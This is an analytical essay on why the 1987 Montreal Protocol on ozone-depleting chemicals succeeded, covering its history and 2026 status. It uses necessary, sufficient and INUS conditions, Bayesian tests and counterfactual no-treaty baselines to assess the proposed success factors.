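# What the Success of the Ozone Treaty Can Show About Necessary and Sufficient Conditions

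## The ozone treaty and the reasons given for its success

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted on 16 September 1987, is an international treaty under which governments agreed to cut, and later to end, the production and use of a group of industrial chemicals. Every state has since joined, which is true of very few treaties. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the common view that no environmental treaty has been more successful. Because of that reputation, people who want treaties on other problems, lately including artificial intelligence, often point to it.

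Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Nearly 90% of it is in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up. Only about three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere are ozone, yet they absorb all of the sun's UV-C radiation and most of its UV-B, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank. Less ozone means more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer crops.

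The chemicals at issue were mainly chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Chemists developed them in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that burned or stank. CFCs do neither, and by the mid-1970s companies were putting them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams, and using them to clean electronic parts. Manufacturers used halons, related compounds that contain bromine, in fire extinguishers.

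### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs endangered the ozone layer because they are so stable. The gases last for decades, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst and is not used up in the reactions, so one atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland predicted this loss from chemistry, before anyone had measured it.

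Some governments acted on the prediction alone. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. International work went more slowly. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a research plan in 1977, governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention, and in March 1985 they signed one in Vienna. The Vienna Convention committed them to research, monitoring and cooperation but did not limit any chemical.

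Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported, also in *Nature*, that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted a loss of that size, and scientists were still arguing over its cause when the negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987. According to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), 24 countries and the European Economic Community supported the first text. It required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze halons. It defined consumption as production plus imports, minus exports. Developing countries that used little had ten extra years to comply.

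The treaty soon became much stricter. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists convened by NASA, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic loss and that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990 governments replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 and agreed on the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the CFC deadline up to 1996.

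| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 1974 | *Nature* publishes Molina and Rowland's CFC hypothesis |
| 1977 | UNEP adopts the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer |
| 1978 | The United States bans non-essential CFC aerosols |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention |
| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the report of the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
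| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel releases its findings |
| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |
| 29 June 1990 | The London Amendment adds more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and sets up the Multilateral Fund |
| 25 November 1992 | The Copenhagen Amendment adds HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs), methyl bromide (a pesticide) and HBFCs |
| 1997 and 1999 | The Montreal and Beijing Amendments bring in trade licensing and further controls |
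| 16 September 2009 | Ratification of the Vienna Convention and the Protocol becomes universal |
| 15 October 2016 | The Kigali Amendment adds HFCs, which spare ozone but warm the climate |
| 2–7 November 2026 | The parties meet in Kigali and settle the fund's budget for 2027–2029 |

Popular accounts often get this order wrong, which matters for working out what caused what. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article for the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), the science journalist Daniel Saraga writes that the Protocol was signed two months before scientists observed the ozone hole. In fact, the hole was reported 28 months before the signing. Saraga also lists the visible hole among the reasons for the treaty's success, but by his own dates it could hardly have contributed to the 1987 agreement. IISD makes the opposite mistake and counts the American aerosol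 ban among the steps that countries took after the discovery of the hole, although the ban came seven years earlier. That error makes American policy look like a response to public fear about Antarctica, when it began as a response to a hypothesis.

### The position at the end of 2026

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The ozone layer is recovering far more slowly because the old gases take decades to clear. According to WMO's summary of the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone was expected to return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed as they were. The next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), so far consists of an executive summary, with the full report due at the end of the year.

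The ozone layer over Antarctica may recover later than projected. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other chemicals, on the old assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that industrial emissions are still delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from feedstocks and space debris at up to a decade.

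Year-to-year changes in the ozone hole are a poor guide to the treaty's success. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat reports that scientists attribute the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at the peak they reached in 2000.

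Much of the treaty's current work concerns climate. HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs, do not harm ozone, but some trap heat thousands of times more effectively than carbon dioxide. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment on phasing HFCs down, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. The new total includes $335 million in unspent money from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the Environmental Investigation Agency's estimate that 2027–2029 would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Atmospheric measurements also show more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for, and the parties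 have asked for more analysis.

### What people credit for the success

Most explanations draw on the same nine success factors, which are circumstances or design features that their proponents say made the treaty work. Several of these proponents were involved with the treaty. Stephen Andersen, a co-author of the 2015 introduction, directed its technology panel for years, and Durwood Zaelke, discussed below, campaigned for the Kigali Amendment. Their involvement gives them firsthand knowledge of the history and reasons to view it favorably.

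Scientific agreement is usually the first reason given for the treaty's success. Peter Haas, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed the idea of an epistemic community, a group of scientists who agree on the facts and also share values and policy goals. This leads them to press for action, whereas government-appointed experts tend to supply the advice politicians want. Canan and colleagues also credit science, but they emphasize the willingness to act before the proof was conclusive and the expert panels that advised the parties directly, without political editing.

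IISD stresses public alarm more than any other factor. The ozone hole became a worldwide sensation, with fears of skin cancer and rumours of sheep going blind. According to IISD, this alarm moved governments from a convention without controls to a treaty with them in two years.

The briefing relies on the legal scholar Hermann Ott for its account of American leadership. Ott argued in 1991 that pressure from Washington drove Japan and the European Commission to agree. In GESDA's article, Matthew Paterson of the University of Manchester adds that Ronald Reagan was near the end of his presidency and wanted a legacy.

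Adil Najam of Boston University, whom Saraga also interviewed, points to two features of the industry. First, there were few producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so when it changed sides the others could follow. Second, substitutes were close at hand. Producers at first said that switching was too hard, then invested quickly in HCFCs and later HFCs. Najam thinks American and European firms saw an advantage in regulation because they were losing ground in the CFC market to newer makers in Mexico, India, China and South Africa, and could move to the replacements sooner.

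The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that favourable costs and benefits help explain the treaty's success. American officials estimated that it would bring the United States far more than it cost, and Sunstein argues that this gave the country a reason to take part regardless of its concern for other countries. American estimates for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change showed costs exceeding benefits. Paterson makes a simpler version of the argument, that nobody minded changing hairspray.

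Frank Biermann of Utrecht University points to two further factors, trade measures against non-parties and payments to poorer countries, which he calls the stick and the carrot. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing both customers and suppliers. The payments came from the Multilateral Fund, which had reached about $4 billion by 2019, and were in addition to the longer deadlines. Biermann does not claim to know which of the two factors did more.

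The remaining reason given for the treaty's success is that its rules could be tightened over time. In The New Indian Express, Zaelke and Zerin Osho, both of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, write that Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP during the negotiations, described Montreal to one of them in Cairo in 2006 as a "start and strengthen" agreement. The parties can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which binds everyone without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only those who ratify it. Expert panels review the science and the substitutes every few years, and their reviews provide the grounds for adjustments and amendments.

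Other explanations are less common. Canan and colleagues give much of the credit to individuals, Tolba above all. Paterson points to the thaw in the Cold War and to UNEP's success in keeping the talks away from the UN General Assembly, since twenty people agree more easily than two hundred.

### Necessary and sufficient

Calling something a factor in a success does not specify how much the success depended on it. Two terms from logic are more exact. A necessary condition is a factor without which the outcome does not occur, and a sufficient condition is a factor, or a set of factors, that guarantees the outcome.

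An old car with a manual gearbox cannot run without fuel, so fuel is necessary. Fuel is not sufficient, because a car with a full tank still will not run if its engine has seized. Fuel, a sound engine, a charged battery and a driver who turns the key are together sufficient. The charged battery is not necessary, however, because the driver can start the car by letting it roll downhill and releasing the clutch. Someone who only watches the car pull away on an ordinary morning, with all the parts working, cannot tell which of them were necessary.

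Anyone who wants to copy the ozone treaty needs to know whether a condition was necessary, sufficient or merely helpful, because that decides what to do first. PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" found in cookware, textiles, food packaging and cosmetics, are a good test, because GESDA's article proposes them as the environmental problem most likely to benefit from the Montreal example. In the article, Ans Kolk of the University of Amsterdam says the big producers lack the incentive CFC makers had to find replacements. If ready substitutes are necessary, negotiators should put their effort into chemistry and expect little from a treaty until substitutes are found. If substitutes are sufficient, chemistry is all they need, and negotiating over funds and trade rules would be a waste of time. If substitutes merely helped in 1987, generous payments or strict trade measures might serve instead,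 and a treaty could start now.

Treating a helpful condition as sufficient or necessary can do harm. In Copenhagen in 2009 the United States, Brazil, China, India and South Africa drafted a climate accord among themselves. Paterson describes this as an attempt to follow the Montreal model of starting with a small group. The countries left out rejected the result as illegitimate. Starting with a small group may well have helped in 1987, but it did not guarantee agreement in 2009. The reverse mistake is to treat every favourable circumstance of 1987 as a requirement and give up on any problem that lacks one. Saraga's experts come close to this when they explain that climate change cannot be solved in the same way because it has many causes, many interests and costly substitutes. IISD draws the opposite lesson from the same treaty: "We saved the ozone layer. We can save the climate." Both inferences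 depend on which of the nine factors were necessary for the treaty's success, and neither source establishes that.

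## Stating a success factor as a claim that can be tested

The claim that payments to poorer countries made the ozone treaty work is too vague to test. "Work" could refer to several events that happened years apart, and "made" could mean that the payments were necessary, sufficient, or only helpful. The outcome has to be defined first, because a factor can be necessary for one outcome and irrelevant to another.

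### Five outcomes and how to measure them

People who call the Montreal Protocol a success may mean that governments signed it, that its first cuts were deep, that nearly all states joined, that production of the chemicals ended, or that the ozone layer began to recover. None of these guarantees the next. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, for instance, but it did not limit any chemical. A treaty can also require deep cuts but attract few members, and production can end decades before the ozone layer recovers.

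Each outcome needs an indicator, a quantity that anyone can look up and that could have turned out badly. Signing is the easiest to measure, with 24 countries and the European Economic Community backing the text in September 1987. The depth of the first cuts is harder to measure. The text required industrial countries to cut the main CFCs by 50%, but that figure compares the target with past production, and a halving is deep only if companies would not have halved production anyway. For membership, the indicator is the number of parties, now 198.

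The Ozone Secretariat's official figure for the end of production is that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The treaty exempts feedstock, so factories still legally make some of these chemicals, and someone who takes "ended" literally would call this outcome incomplete.

Recovery is the hardest to measure. One possible measure is the ozone mass deficit, the weight of ozone missing from the Antarctic hole. Scientists calculate it against a threshold of 220 Dobson units, which measure the amount of ozone overhead. WMO (2026) reports that the deficit in 2025 peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 mean of 50.1 million. The deficit reflects both the area and the depth of the hole, which do not always increase together. The unusually large hole of 2026 was not as deep as other large ones, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*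 (2026).

Weather affects each year's ozone level, so the indicator should be an average over several seasons. Another option is to measure the ozone-depleting chemicals instead. According to WMO's figures, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. However, this is evidence about the cause of the damage, and testing a claim about ozone still requires measuring ozone.

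### One factor against five outcomes

Governments agreed on the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990. *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) dates its permanent establishment to the Copenhagen meeting of 1992. Either way, governments had signed the treaty and accepted the first cuts years before the fund existed.

| Outcome | Indicator | Value | Did the fund exist? | Could payments have been necessary? |
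|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments signed a treaty | Governments backing the text in September 1987 | 24 countries and the EEC | No | No |
| The first cuts were deep | Cut in the main CFCs that the 1987 text required | 50% by the end of the 1990s | No | No |
| Nearly all states joined | Number of parties | 198 | For most of the period | Possibly |
| Production ended | Share of ozone-depleting substances phased out | 99.5% | For most of the period | Possibly |
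| Ozone began to recover | Ozone mass deficit, averaged over several years | 27% below the 1990–2010 mean in 2025, a single year | Yes | Possibly |

The claim that payments were necessary is therefore false for the signing and the halving, but may be true for the other outcomes. Whether recovery required payments depends on how much of the chemicals poorer countries would have produced without the money. If cuts in the industrial countries were enough to bring the chemicals down from their peak, recovery could have begun without the fund and then stalled.

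Small changes in wording can change the answer. At the 1990 London meeting, governments both set up the fund and agreed to end CFC production completely. Someone who considers the earlier halving modest will therefore find that the fund was present when the cuts became deep.

Poorer countries may have backed the 1987 text because they expected money later. But the expectation of payment is a different factor from payment, and it needs its own evidence, such as a record of what richer countries promised. Poorer countries may also not have needed money in 1987, because the text gave those that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply. In that case, the delay won their support in 1987, as payments did later. It is quite common for one factor to substitute for another in this way, and the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" don't describe it well.

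### Necessary, sufficient, INUS or helpful

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie addresses this problem by imagining experts who conclude that an electrical short circuit caused a house fire. They know the short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house. They also know it was not sufficient, since there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. When they call the short circuit the cause, they mean that it was sufficient together with the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and that those two would not have been sufficient without it.

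Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, from the initials of "*insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition which is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*". In symbols, the outcome occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the factor, X is whatever else is needed alongside A, and Y stands for all the other ways of getting the same outcome. For A to be an INUS condition, neither A nor X can be sufficient alone.

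Suppose, for illustration, that a poorer country stops making CFCs exactly when substitutes are on sale and either someone pays for the switch or trade penalties are heavy. Payments and heavy penalties are then both INUS conditions. Substitutes are necessary because they belong to both combinations. Mackie allowed that an INUS condition may also be necessary if it belongs to every combination that works.

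Saying that payments *caused* a country to stop goes further than saying that they belong to such a formula. On Mackie's account the speaker also claims that the payments were made [...]

 on that occasion, that substitutes were on sale, and that no other working combination was in place. The last part is awkward for the ozone treaty, which had trade measures as well as a fund. If both were strong enough, the country would have stopped without the money.

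A factor may also be merely helpful, meaning that it makes the outcome earlier, cheaper or more likely, but the outcome could have happened without it. Whether a factor is necessary or merely helpful also depends on how the outcome is worded. If payments brought the end of production forward by three years, they were helpful for "production ended" and may have been necessary for "production ended by 2010".

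| Kind of condition | The claim about payments and the end of production | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Without payments, production does not end | One comparable country that stopped without payments |
| Sufficient | With payments, production always ends | One country that took the payments and carried on |
| INUS | Payments completed a combination that was enough, and other combinations would also do | Evidence that the rest of the combination was enough by itself |
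| Helpful | Payments made the end earlier, cheaper or more likely | Evidence that unfunded countries stopped as often, as fast and as cheaply |

The claim also has to specify which cases it covers. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field, and he illustrates it with influenza. Among people in general, a virus explains why some get influenza. Among people exposed to the virus, something else must explain why only some fall ill. Similarly, across all environmental problems, scientific agreement may well distinguish those with treaties from those without. Among problems on which scientists already agree, it cannot explain the difference, and the number of producers or the price of substitutes may matter more. Two people who disagree about whether science was "the key" to the ozone treaty may be comparing the treaty with different sets of cases.

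### What a single success can rule out

A single success without a factor shows that the factor is not necessary for that outcome, whatever happened in other cases. For example, countries signed the ozone treaty without payments, so payments were not necessary for the signing.

Another possible success factor is graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. Research on villages and fishing communities has found them important for managing shared resources. To see whether lessons from such small communities apply to a global pollutant, Epstein and colleagues coded the ozone case in a database of about 200 variables. They found no graduated sanctions before or after 1989. If they are right, graduated sanctions were not necessary for any of the five outcomes.

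That result depends on how sanctions are coded. Epstein and colleagues write that there was no sanctioning of any form at the international level, yet the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Their coding is defensible because penalties on outsiders differ from penalties on members who break the rules. But a researcher with a broader definition of a sanction would record one as present, and the case would no longer refute the claim that sanctions are necessary. Epstein and colleagues also suggest that graduated sanctions may be less applicable among nations, but a single case can't support that. Sanctions might help in another treaty, or complete a combination of conditions that would otherwise be insufficient.

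A single success proves much less when the factor was present. Suppose that few companies made CFCs and the treaty succeeded. The outcome would be the same whether having few producers was necessary, was one of several ways to get companies to cooperate, or made no difference. The success also doesn't show that having few producers is sufficient. Testing that requires looking at other problems with few producers to see whether any of the negotiations failed.

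Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, illustrates the point with revolutions. Suppose a theory holds that a state crisis is sufficient for a social revolution. If the United States had such a crisis in 1876, the theory is wrong, because no revolution followed. A researcher who studies only revolutions would miss this case.

To learn more from the ozone case, Epstein and colleagues split it into two periods, 1977–1988 and 1989–2012, and compare 13 social, technological and institutional factors across them. Eleven of the factors changed. Leadership was present in both periods, and graduated sanctions were absent in both. Because eleven factors changed along with the outcome, the comparison cannot show which ones mattered, and Epstein and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from one case.

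Epstein and colleagues' table lists technological substitutes and scientific consensus as absent in the earlier period, when governments signed the Protocol. Taken literally, this means neither was necessary for the signing, but the period is twelve years long, and a factor missing in 1977 could have been present by 1987. They also write that DuPont's research had produced substitutes, which gave the company a reason to want strict rules. A testable claim therefore needs a date and a threshold, for example "by September 1987 at least one large producer had a substitute that it could sell".

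### How much each further success adds

A success that had the factor is some evidence that the factor is necessary, but not proof. Dion calculated the strength of this evidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Let *p* be the probability, before looking at any case, that the factor is necessary. If it is necessary, every success has it, so the chance of finding it in any given success is 1. If it is not necessary, it will still turn up in some successes for other reasons. Let *q* be the share of successes that would have it in that case. Now take *k* successes and suppose that all of them had the factor. The probability of such a run is 1 if the factor is necessary and *q* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *q*^*k*, if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives

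probability that the factor is necessary = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*^*k*)

With *p* and *q* both at 0.5, one success raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67, and five raise it to 0.97. Each success multiplies the odds by 1/*q*. This is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A success doubles the odds when *q* is 0.5 but multiplies them by only 1.11 when *q* is 0.9.

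| Successes, all with the factor | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

All the values assume that *p* is 0.5. A single success without the factor would bring the probability down to zero.

Dion defends small comparative studies against critics who object to choosing cases by their outcome. Dion argues that the objection fails for claims of necessity, because only a success that lacked the factor can refute such a claim. Failures are consistent with it whether or not they had the factor. Choosing only successes does weaken the evidence for a claim of sufficiency, because it leaves out the failures that could refute that claim.

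The formula requires that nobody picked the successes because they had the factor, but such selection can happen by accident. Dion notes that the sociologist Theda Skocpol came to study the French Revolution through work on political development in western Europe, a literature that already emphasises crises of the state. Someone who looks for treaty successes in the literature on industrial chemicals will likewise find many concentrated industries. Imitation causes a similar problem. If later negotiators put trade measures into their treaties because Montreal had them, those treaties would have the measures whether or not they were needed, which raises *q*.

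For the ozone treaty, *k* is 1. Under the table's most favourable assumptions, the probability for a factor that was present rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so Dion is right that one case can teach us something. But it helps little in choosing between factors, because every factor that was present and has the same *p* and *q* gains exactly as much. The ozone treaty by itself therefore gives no reason to rank few producers above public alarm or expert panels.

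### Why common factors pass too easily

The main concern is the right-hand column of the table. A factor that nearly every success would have anyway will pass test after test, but each pass is very weak evidence. When *q* is 0.9, reaching 0.95 takes 28 successes in a row. (Dion's table gives 29, one more than the formula requires.) Probably no one could list 28 global environmental treaties as successful as Montreal.

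Initial doubt about the factor is easier to overcome. If *p* is only 0.1 but *q* is 0.5, eight successes are enough. If "necessary" means present in 95% of successes instead of all of them, a looser definition that Dion also considers, a *q* of 0.9 requires more than fifty successes.

Dion's example of a trivially necessary condition for social revolution is a tax system. Every state that has had a revolution probably had taxes. Even if a revolution could not occur without them, we would learn little from this, because the countries without revolutions had taxes too. The equivalent for treaties would be that governments had diplomats, or that an international organisation hosted the talks. Both were true of the Montreal Protocol and of a great many negotiations that failed.

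Vague wording can make an interesting factor trivial. Under "leadership", for example, Epstein and colleagues credit DuPont, UNEP and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. If a company, a UN agency or a diplomat can count as a leader, it is hard to imagine a successful treaty in which a historian could not find one, so *q* is close to 1. Dion makes the same point about Skocpol's theory, whose most troublesome critic suspects that a brief look would find a crisis in any state. "The largest producer publicly supported controls before the signing" is a much better claim than "there was leadership", because it could easily have been false.

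Because *q* matters so much, it should be estimated from evidence, such as negotiations that failed. If failed negotiations had the factor as often as successful ones, the factor is probably common everywhere and *q* is high. Methodologists have disagreed about what part failures should play. In 2002 Jason Seawright proposed a different Bayesian test that also counts cases without the outcome. Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz replied in *Watching Your Posterior* that his test amounted to a fundamental critique of earlier procedures, including theirs and Dion's. On either view, anyone who says that a factor was necessary for the ozone treaty should also say how often it occurs in negotiations that fail.

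### The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency

Dion's formula applies to the claim that every success, without exception, has the factor. Few claims about treaties are that strong. Usually people mean that a particular treaty would probably have failed without the factor, whatever happened elsewhere. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two quantities for such claims in *Probabilities of causation* (1999).

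The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the factor, given that neither occurred. The two can differ considerably. Explaining the ozone treaty's success calls for the probability of necessity, while deciding whether to set up a fund for an unsolved problem that lacks one calls for the probability of sufficiency.

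Suppose, using invented numbers, that negotiations with some factor succeed 60% of the time and those without it 20% of the time. Of 100 negotiations with the factor, 60 succeed, and 20 of those would have succeeded anyway, so the factor made the difference in 40. The probability of necessity is therefore 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Of 100 negotiations without the factor, 80 fail, and the factor would have turned 40 of those into successes. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 40 out of 80, or 0.50.

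In this example the factor is neither necessary nor sufficient in the strict sense, since some negotiations succeed without it and some fail with it. But it triples the rate of success, so it was probably needed in any given success that had it. Courts have often reasoned this way when holding someone responsible for an illness if the exposure more than doubled the risk. When the risk exactly doubles, the probability that the exposure was needed for the illness is one half, and above that it is more likely than not.

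The calculation rests on two assumptions, which the follow-up paper *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) sets out in detail. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that negotiations with the factor would have succeeded as often without it as the negotiations that actually lacked it. The effect of payments could be confounded because rich countries may offer money mainly when talks are already going well. If the funded talks would have succeeded 45% of the time without money, then only 15 of the 60 successes depended on it, and the probability of necessity falls from 0.67 to 0.25.

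The other assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is that the factor never hurts. Payments might hurt if some governments held out for more money and the talks collapsed. In the extreme case, payments cause the collapse of all 20 negotiations that would have succeeded without them, so all 60 successes with payments depended on the payments. Without monotonicity, the probability of necessity could therefore be anything from 0.67 to 1, and the probability of sufficiency anything from 0.50 to 0.75. The simple calculation gives the lower end of each range. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the same definitions, and the same kind of bounds where exact values cannot be calculated, so newer statistical tools have not removed the need for these assumptions.

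The ozone treaty cannot supply the two rates. It is one success, so if the factor was present, it adds one to the count of successes with the factor. The calculation also needs the number of failures with the factor, successes without it and failures without it. Estimating a probability of necessity for the Montreal Protocol itself requires either collecting those other cases and arguing that they resemble it, or directly estimating what would have happened without the factor.

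## Estimating what would have happened without the treaty

World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the signing, according to the UN data that the economist Eugenie Dugoua used in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). How much of that fall the treaty caused depends on what production would have been without it, which nobody could observe. The no-treaty baseline is a counterfactual, meaning a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. It is the estimated path of production, emissions or ozone without the Montreal Protocol. Claims about success factors depend on this baseline, because if companies would have stopped making CFCs by 2000 anyway, trade penalties and payments can explain little of the fall.

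### Rules for a usable counterfactual

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1991 that anyone who names a cause in a single case relies on a counterfactual, stated or not. The claim that the treaty ended CFC production, for example, implies that production would have continued without it. Fearon, and later Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin in a 1996 book on counterfactuals in world politics, proposed tests for such claims. A good counterfactual should change as little history as possible. Its other assumptions should be compatible with that change, a requirement Fearon calls cotenability. It should also state the steps that lead from the change to the different outcome.

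"No Montreal Protocol" fails the first test until someone specifies what went differently. The smallest change is that the talks collapsed in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the outcome was in doubt until the last minute. As Dugoua summarises his account, Ronald Reagan unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty, and the United Kingdom, the most prominent European opponent, had just given up the presidency of the European Community. Reagan could easily have sided with his administration, and the final talks could have taken place while Britain still held the presidency.

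If governments had not signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they would still have signed the Vienna Convention, and scientists would still have reported the ozone hole. Six months later, the Ozone Trends Panel would still have blamed CFCs. It seems unlikely that governments would then have done nothing for decades. They might well have signed an agreement in 1989 or 1990, in which case the Protocol's effect is the difference made by acting two or three years earlier.

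The other version is that governments never reached a treaty. This is a much larger change, and anyone using it has to explain why the talks kept failing while the ozone layer got thinner, and what the United States and the European countries would have done at home. People who credit the treaty with saving the ozone layer usually have this version in mind, but they seldom say so.

The required steps in a no-treaty story are easier to fill in because something similar had already happened. Dugoua cites the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson's finding that manufacturers began research on substitutes in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981. The manufacturers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they saw little sign of regulation. Without the treaty, the same thing could plausibly have happened again, with companies expecting no rules, spending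 little on substitutes and continuing to sell CFCs.

### What the "world avoided" models calculate

The most dramatic estimates of the treaty's effect come from atmospheric scientists, who call their no-treaty scenario "the world avoided". In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a computer model that calculates atmospheric chemistry, temperature and winds together. They assumed that nobody had ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and that production grew by 3% a year.

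In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses lasted all year instead of only in spring. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and ozone there fell almost to zero. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes.

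In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Paul Young and colleagues used models to calculate how much the extra ultraviolet light would have damaged plants without the treaty. Plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, which could have warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves. Mark England and Lorenzo Polvani estimated in 2023 that the treaty is delaying the first ice-free Arctic summer by up to 15 years.

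These models simulate what would happen to the atmosphere if CFC production kept growing. The scientists chose the growth rate, and nothing that happens to the simulated ozone can change it. As a forecast of politics, the scenario fails the cotenability test, because companies would have to increase production every year while sunburn became twice as bad and everyone knew the cause. Newman and colleagues also removed all regulation, including the American aerosol ban of 1978, nine years before the treaty. The gap between their simulated world and the real one is therefore the combined effect of the treaty, national laws, consumers' choices and whatever else reduced production. It is a good estimate of the value of getting rid of the chemicals, but crediting all of it to the treaty requires a separate argument that no government would otherwise have acted.

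A growth rate of 3% is also hard to derive from past production. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, a working paper later published in *Environmental & Resource Economics*, report world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main compounds. It rose from 544 tons in 1934 to about 812,500 tons in 1974, fell by an average of 3.5% a year until 1982, and then grew by 6.15% a year from 1983 to 1987. At those rates, production in 1987 was almost the same as in 1974. Projecting from the five years before the treaty therefore gives fast growth, while projecting from the thirteen years before it gives almost none. The figures leave out other compounds for which demand was growing, such as the CFC used to clean electronic parts.

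### The fall in aerosols before 1987

The decline after 1974 is the best evidence of what countries and companies did about CFCs without a treaty. They mostly targeted spray cans. After the American, Canadian, Swedish and Norwegian bans, the European Community promised in 1980 to cap production capacity and cut CFC use in aerosols by 30%. DuPont took CFCs out of its own spray products because it was worried about its image, according to Dugoua.

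The aerosol bans cost little because pump sprays could replace aerosol cans, and roll-on deodorants could replace spray-on ones. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to freeze the other uses of CFCs, industry blocked the proposal. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents required new chemicals, and Dugoua finds that the aerosol bans led to almost no research on them.

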